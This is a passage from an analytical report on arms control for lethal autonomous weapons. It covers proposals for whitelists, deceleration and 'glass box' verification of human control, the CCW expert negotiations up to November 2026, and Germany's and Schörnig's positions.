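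A whitelist avoids having to define autonomy, but it needs definitions of its own. States would have to agree on what counts as a clearly defined battlefield, a highly dynamic environment or a destabilising scenario. For example, the whitelist seems to permit a sentry gun that shoots at people who approach a base, because the gun defends a perimeter. The ban on targeted killing would rule the gun out only if the phrase covers any attack aimed at people, and not just the hunting down of chosen individuals. Gubrud and Altmann are clearer, since they would never allow a machine to engage human targets autonomously. Alwardt and Schörnig accept that arms control needs clear definitions and that finding common answers will take long negotiations, but they do not acknowledge that their complaint about the word "meaningful" also applies to their own list.

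Air combat between uncrewed systems is the more surprising entry. It puts no pilots at risk and, over open sea, few civilians, so the humanitarian case against it is weak. The security case is much stronger, because such combat is the encounter between two autonomous systems that Koch and Schörnig had warned about in 2017. The ban on destabilising uses might exclude it in a crisis and allow it once a war has begun. But a clash between drones over disputed waters could turn the crisis into a war, and either the drones would have to distinguish between the two situations or their commanders would have to do so before sending them.

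### A missile at two speeds

The two proposals also have to be compatible. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warship detects a missile 30 km away and its crew needs 40 seconds to decide whether to fire. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives after 100 seconds, so the crew can decide with a minute to spare. At 900 metres per second, it arrives after about 33 seconds, before the crew has decided.

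A treaty that required a 40-second pause before every shot would leave the ship defenceless against the faster missile, so no navy would sign it. A whitelist that permitted all automatic defence of ships would solve that problem, but it would also let the system fire at once on the slower missile, even though the crew had ample time. A pause matters most with slower targets because one could be an airliner, which at 250 metres per second would take two minutes to cover the same distance.

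The proposals are compatible only if the permission depends on the time available as well as on the place and the type of weapon. Gubrud and Altmann suggested such a rule in a 2013 working paper. They would exempt defences against missiles and artillery shells where people are in danger and human reactions are too slow. Even then, the system should wait as long as is safe before firing, so that a person can decide. If the ship's gun must fire at least 10 seconds before impact, the crew has up to 90 seconds to respond to the slower missile and about 23 seconds to respond to the faster one, after which the system fires by itself. Alwardt and Schörnig cite the working paper for its ideas on verification but do not take up the rule, which would have connected their two proposals.

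The example also shows a limit of deceleration. The attacker chooses the missile's speed and therefore how long the defender has to think. With the 10-second margin, the crew has less than its full 40 seconds once a missile exceeds 600 metres per second, and faster missiles widen the exemption for automatic fire. Better sensors can give the defender some of that time back, but a treaty that slows only the defence will become less effective as missiles improve. A speed limit would also have to cover the attacking weapons, which states are least likely to slow down.

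### Checking what software does

Both proposals depend on verification, but Alwardt and Schörnig say that nobody has yet found a way to verify software. Schörnig had already published two related pieces in 2019. One was *Unmanned Systems*, a book chapter on robotics as a challenge for arms control, and the other was a conference paper on verification in *Science Peace Security ’19* (Reuter, Altmann et al., 2019).

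He wrote there that verification did not have to provide complete certainty. It had to give each side enough information to trust the agreement without exposing secrets that would help an attacker, make cheating not worthwhile, and give the others enough warning to react. Software makes this harder because inspectors cannot judge it from outside. Sauer points out in his study for Metis that they can easily count twenty uncrewed aircraft but cannot see whether the aircraft can fight as an autonomous swarm. They would have to examine the code, and Alwardt expects states to refuse because they want their weapons treated as black boxes. Even a state that agreed could load a different program soon after the inspectors left.

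New technology might help inspectors, but Schörnig expected states to distrust it. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over Europe and North America, no country certified digital equipment for one of its planes until Russia did in 2014. Inspected states would also want to be sure that software analysing data for inspectors looks only for what the treaty allows. Making the algorithm explainable could reassure them, but Schörnig saw a paradox in this, because the same research could make machine learning acceptable in autonomous weapons, where armed forces had so far considered it too unpredictable.

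Gubrud and Altmann avoid the problem by checking attacks instead of software. Their treaty would require a person to select each target and order each attack, and states would have to keep evidence that this happened. The console would record what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A sealed device on the console, called the "glass box" because everyone may know how it works, would store only the time and a hash, a short code computed from the record. If anyone later changed even one bit of the record, it would no longer match the hash.

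A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires. Immediately after the attack order, the console sends its code and time stamp to the weapon, where the box stores them. This shows that the two were in contact, and the order must carry an earlier time than the shot. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, which reveal nothing about tactics or technology. If they later suspect that a weapon acted by itself, they ask the state for the full record and compute the code again. Alwardt and Schörnig describe the box more simply, as a device that records operational data for inspectors to analyse. They don't mention that the data stay with the state, the feature most likely to persuade suspicious generals.

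A matching code proves that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was genuine to begin with or that the person whose hands appear in the video thought about the target. The inventors concede in their working paper that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, calls for systematic study of how states might cheat. He also lists automatic close-in defences and weapons that destroy themselves in the attack as unresolved problems. He thinks the costs would be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, and he regards political will as the main problem.

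The more serious difficulty is timing. Altmann expects inspectors to see the records months after an attack, when they no longer matter for the fighting. That may be early enough to establish responsibility for an unlawful strike, but it is too late to stop an escalation that takes minutes or to give the early warning that Schörnig asked of verification in 2019. Gubrud and Altmann reply in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the records would deter cheating when combined with inspections and national intelligence, because a state could hardly hide a large programme. But they concede in their working paper that weapons of strategic concern may need stronger measures. The glass box therefore suits the humanitarian problems that Alwardt and Schörnig consider overemphasised better than the instability they worry about most. They present it as a promising preliminary idea and do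 not discuss the delay.

The glass box also weakens Alwardt and Schörnig's complaint that MHC lacks criteria others can check, because Gubrud and Altmann designed it to check human control. But its records could also help verify deceleration, by showing how long an operator looked at a target before ordering the attack and whether a ship's defences waited for the crew when there was time. A minimum interval is easier to audit than the quality of someone's judgement, which is probably the best reason to write deceleration into a treaty alongside human control.

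There has been little research on such methods. Besides the glass box, Alwardt and Schörnig could cite iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a brief overview by an international expert panel, which did not set out to design a verification regime. In 2023 Alwardt and Kühne still called software verification an unsolved problem. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Kallenborn also argued for checks after the event, drawing on the forensic examination of drones.

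Alwardt and Schörnig do not accept the gap as a reason to wait. They argue that states that want regulation need verification before they can agree to it, while other states use the lack of verification as an excuse. Schörnig ended his 2019 paper with the same warning about technological excuses for inaction.

### A forum outside the CCW

Alwardt and Schörnig suggest that a new forum, separate from the CCW, could help. The CCW deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, and much of the acceleration they fear comes from networks and command software that do not kill anyone by themselves. States would first have to agree on how automated weapons affect their security, then on what causes these effects, and finally on rules and ways to verify compliance. They also recommend expert dialogues and smaller, less formal meetings, which should include countries with little experience of arms control.

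Some campaigners had also considered leaving the CCW, so that willing states could adopt a ban without the consent of the major military powers. Alwardt and Schörnig, by contrast, need those powers to take part, because a speed limit that the fastest armed forces ignored would disadvantage everyone who observed it. They do not say who should convene the forum, how it would take decisions or why the United States, Russia and China would attend.

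States could begin with steps smaller than a treaty. Alwardt proposed voluntary transparency by states that develop or operate uncrewed weapons, as an interim measure until verification improves. Altmann later suggested that, before any treaty exists, states could start to seal records of their remote-controlled attacks and leave the codes with an intermediary they trust. Neither step would limit any weapons, but the second would test the glass box in practice, and governments could try it without first defining "autonomous" or "meaningful".

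## Geneva, Germany and Schörnig's later work, 2022–2026

States did not create the separate forum that Alwardt and Schörnig had suggested, and the talks on LAWS stayed in the CCW. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and refused to take part in a formal GGE session that March. The group's task was vague in any case. Its December 2021 mandate, quoted in its official report (CCW 2022), was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

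### The rolling text

In November 2023 the members gave the GGE a more definite task, which was to formulate a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a decision that CCW (2025) repeats. An instrument can be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so states that disagreed about its legal force could still draft it together. A Dutch briefing, Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, notes that this was the GGE's first three-year mandate. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will was less impressed, and its *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* argued that after ten years of discussion, only a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument would be a meaningful advance.

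In 2024 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. Drafting was slow partly because the group met only ten days a year. The wider CCW membership gave the drafting little more attention, and its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

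One dispute was about what counts as a LAWS. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) described it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The words limiting this description to the CCW were still in square brackets, meaning they had not been agreed. A United Nations transcript shows that on 1 September 2026, three days before the group's mandate ran out, Germany, Israel, Japan and several others were still waiting to speak on the point.

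The other main dispute was about the human role. Instead of MHC, the draft used "context appropriate human judgment and control", which ThePrint quoted during the March 2026 session. This removed the word "meaningful", which Alwardt and Schörnig had objected to, but "context appropriate" is no easier to define. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants in the January consultations also wanted the draft to restore earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. Russia and the United States maintained that existing law was enough.

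In den Bosch told delegates at the opening of the last session that they had to deliver a set of elements, "[n]othing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The delegates adopted a report by consensus on 4 September.

### What the experts agreed

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the agreed elements in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The characterisation keeps the core of the December draft and adds that a weapon is not a LAWS if the people who plan or carry out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing.

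The exception affects which of the cases discussed by Schörnig and others count as LAWS. A Harpy probably would, since nobody chooses the particular radar it attacks. The strike by Ekelhof's F-16 pilot would not, because other people had chosen the target in advance. Neither would an attack in which software finds and ranks the targets and an officer accepts its first suggestion. The assistance software that had worried Schörnig since 2014 therefore falls largely outside the definition.

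The elements require states to use LAWS only under a responsible human chain of command. States should suitably limit an operation's target types, duration, area and scale, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The limits on use resemble the factors Alwardt proposed in 2021, although nothing indicates that the delegates took them from him.

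Delegates assessed the result a week later at a meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records their disagreement. The United States praised the characterisation, which it said had "long eluded" the group, and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that the text no longer referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker. It also regretted that the report did not acknowledge the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

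The ICRC's assessment became less favourable between August and November. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC commended the chair and the members for the draft and identified real areas of convergence in it. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC concluded in a later paper for the review conference that the experts had failed to agree on the substance of prohibitions and restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL. It still wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

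### The decision of November 2026

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, called on CCW members to move to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several incompatible proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year. The United States argued for a non-binding instrument, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and adapt as technology changed. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. It proposed a five-year timetable ending at the next review conference in 2031.

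| | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal with majority support | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia's position left less room for agreement than the American one. In September its delegate had seen no convincing reason for additional restrictions and had wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form. At the conference Russia objected to the agenda and the rules of procedure, and the members never adopted either.

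The talks ended after four o'clock in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He reports that supporters of a treaty gradually gave up the word "protocol", until at about two o'clock the text proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been dropped. Løvold is a partisan witness to closed meetings, but a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), also describes hours of argument over a few words and attributes the weakened outcome to Russian opposition.

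The GGE now has until 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus. It is to specify how IHL applies to LAWS, propose measures that help states comply, and consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will also recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol, since states have not agreed that the rules will bind them. The 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", but applied it to possible measures, so the progress is the move to an instrument.

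ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate", and Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere.

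### Germany between the camps

Germany started in the middle camp. In 2017 it proposed a political declaration with France, and in 2019 it welcomed the eleven guiding principles.

By 2025 Germany wanted more than principles. It supported the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which called the rolling text a sufficient basis for fulfilling the group's mandate. The statement also endorsed the "two-tier" approach, under which states prohibit some types of LAWS and restrict the design and use of the others. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper on behalf of 44 states, including Germany, France, Italy and Pakistan. These states no longer fit neatly into the three camps of 2021.

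Germany was careful about the next step, though. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called the experts' report an excellent result, given how many ways the process could have failed. He hoped for a "meaningful instrument" but did not ask for a negotiating mandate or say that the instrument should be binding. At the same meeting, France said that the new mandate could be for negotiations, and Switzerland named a legally binding instrument as its goal. Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore had also circulated a paper on the options, one of which was to continue the existing mandate. Brazil rejected that option as unacceptable. Belgium later joined the seven states that demanded a protocol within a year, but Germany did not.

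Germany's policy for its own armed forces, the Bundeswehr, is as broad as its diplomacy. In a working paper for the CCW, Germany (2024) called it paramount that states develop, deploy and use any weapon system only within a framework of human control. The word "framework" suggests control by the whole organisation, as Ekelhof describes it, more than approval of each shot by one person. That leaves room for weapons that finish an attack alone. The German company Helsing, for example, advertises that its HX-2 drone can attack targets without a continuous data link. Few people would say that control is missing if an operator picked the target before the link broke, but the policy does not settle whether an officer's decision to send the drone into an area is enough control when the drone finds a target afterwards.

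### Schörnig's later work

Schörnig's publications after 2022 deal more with military AI in general than with LAWS. He and Thomas Reinhold, a computer scientist at PRIF, edited the volume *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose subtitle describes machine learning in the military as "Janus-faced". His own chapter covers the more hopeful side of the subject, the use of AI as a tool of arms control, which he had first raised in 2018.

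He also co-wrote *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026) with ten others. It is a chapter in the *Friedensgutachten*, the yearly report of Germany's peace research institutes, and covers topics from missile defence to biotechnology. Christopher Daase of PRIF coordinated the chapter. Its individual parts are unsigned, so Schörnig shares responsibility for its judgements on LAWS but may not have written them.

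The chapter calls a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons "unrealistisch" in 2026. This is a forecast about states, not a changed view of the weapons, but it goes further than the article with Alwardt, which said only that a complete ban might be unachievable for now. None of the chapter's eight recommendations concerns LAWS. They include proposals that Germany promote the acceptance of AI in verification, perhaps starting with a workshop, and seek a moratorium on new land-based medium-range missiles. In 2013, Schörnig wanted Germany to use its diplomatic influence to support a ban on autonomous combat systems.

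The chapter is more positive about human control than the article was. According to the chapter, weapons have been technically able to make the decision to attack for years, yet people still usually make it. The chapter interprets this as a sign that the international debate since 2014, with its demand for meaningful human control, has had an effect. Alwardt and Schörnig had argued that practice had already overtaken the concept in some cases. Both claims can be true, since a norm may restrain armed forces in one kind of operation and fail in another. But the chapter offers no evidence that the debate caused the restraint. Commanders may not trust the software yet, or may prefer to rely on a pilot to tell a tank from a decoy.

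The chapter says the restraint is likely to come under pressure, partly because of jamming. In Ukraine some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which avoids the problem but limits how far and how freely they fly. Manufacturers are working on drones that attack certain targets, such as radars, entirely by themselves. Schörnig predicted in 2014 that jamming would push armed forces towards such autonomy, and of his early arguments this one has held up best. The chapter also cites the dispute between the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, and the AI company Anthropic as evidence that moral objections achieve little against power politics.

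The chapter also explains the stalemate differently, attributing it to disputes over definitions and vetoes by technologically leading states. It does not repeat the article's claim that campaigners used the wrong arguments. The two accounts are compatible, because a veto is how a state blocks an agreement, and the article tried to explain why states wanted to block one. But the chapter omits the article's main idea, the neglected security perspective. It also omits deceleration, although the authors note that AI speeds up military operations.

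The chapter is too pessimistic about Geneva on two points. It states that vetoes and disputes over definitions block all progress, but the GGE agreed on a characterisation a few months after the chapter was published. It also claims that the draft under discussion contained no ban, but the joint statement of September 2025 had described prohibitions on some types of LAWS as part of the text. The claim presumably refers to a general ban, which the draft did not contain.

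They add that the debate has meanwhile left the UN framework. "Left" is too strong, since the UN debate drew 163 votes in New York and ran late into the night for a week in Geneva, but a second track now exists. Since 2023 governments have also discussed military AI at the REAIM conferences (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), where companies and civil society play a larger part. In 2024, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action" there, which includes human control and requirements for reliability. The United States also published its own political declaration, which the chapter dates to 2024 but which first appeared in February 2023.

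### Which arguments moved the talks

The talks advanced mainly through the legal arguments of the humanitarian route. The experts' report is based on international humanitarian law and treats control and human judgement as means of complying with it. Even Russia and the United States accepted the report. Alwardt and Schörnig had not expected legal arguments to have that much influence on the leading powers.

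They were more accurate about ethics. Cuba and Panama both regretted that the final report left out ethical considerations, and the bans on targeting people that the ICRC wants were also dropped. They had also feared that states would accept human control but make it meaningless. Italy's delegate said people exercise the control described in the report "directly or indirectly", and Russia wants each government to decide what form it takes. A state could meet that standard with very little supervision.

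The agreement on law also had a drawback, which Alwardt and Schörnig's dilemma about weapons reviews helps to explain. States easily agreed on legal principles they already accepted, but the consensus broke down when most of them wanted to add to the law. In November the United States said that nobody had shown a need for new limits.

Security arguments played only a small part in the September debate. Austria mentioned the effect of autonomous weapons on peace and security in a single clause of a statement about law and human control. Alwardt and Schörnig had hoped that self-interest would make major powers accept limits, but India cited security as a reason to go slowly, pointing out that states "inhabit different security realities" and asking for more time to deliberate. Nobody argued at length that fast autonomous weapons endanger the states that own them, so Alwardt and Schörnig's argument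 has still not been properly tested in Geneva.

Verification played hardly any part. The French delegate listed "verification measures" among the contents of the report, but the chair's summary mentions none, and France may have meant testing or legal reviews. The United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL to LAWS, which would build some confidence but would not let inspectors check an attack. The published accounts of the report also mention no measure that would slow decisions down.

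REAIM comes closest to the forum that Alwardt and Schörnig wanted. It covers military AI well beyond lethal weapons, including the command software that the CCW leaves out. But it produces voluntary guidelines, whereas they wanted a forum that would lead to rules and ways to check compliance. Løvold and other disappointed campaigners have in mind a different forum, in which willing states would write a treaty without the major powers. Singapore warned in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Alwardt and Schörnig wanted those states to take part for the same reason.

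However, a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, out of 128 members of the convention. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate and then declined to join. Their resistance suggests that they expect a protocol to affect them even if they do not join, perhaps by making the weapons disreputable. India said openly that states should avoid stigmatising the technology. A systematic case about escalation and proliferation might still have some influence on Washington, which at least asks for evidence that new limits are needed. It is harder to imagine what argument would have moved the Russian delegation, whose head reportedly said that he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.
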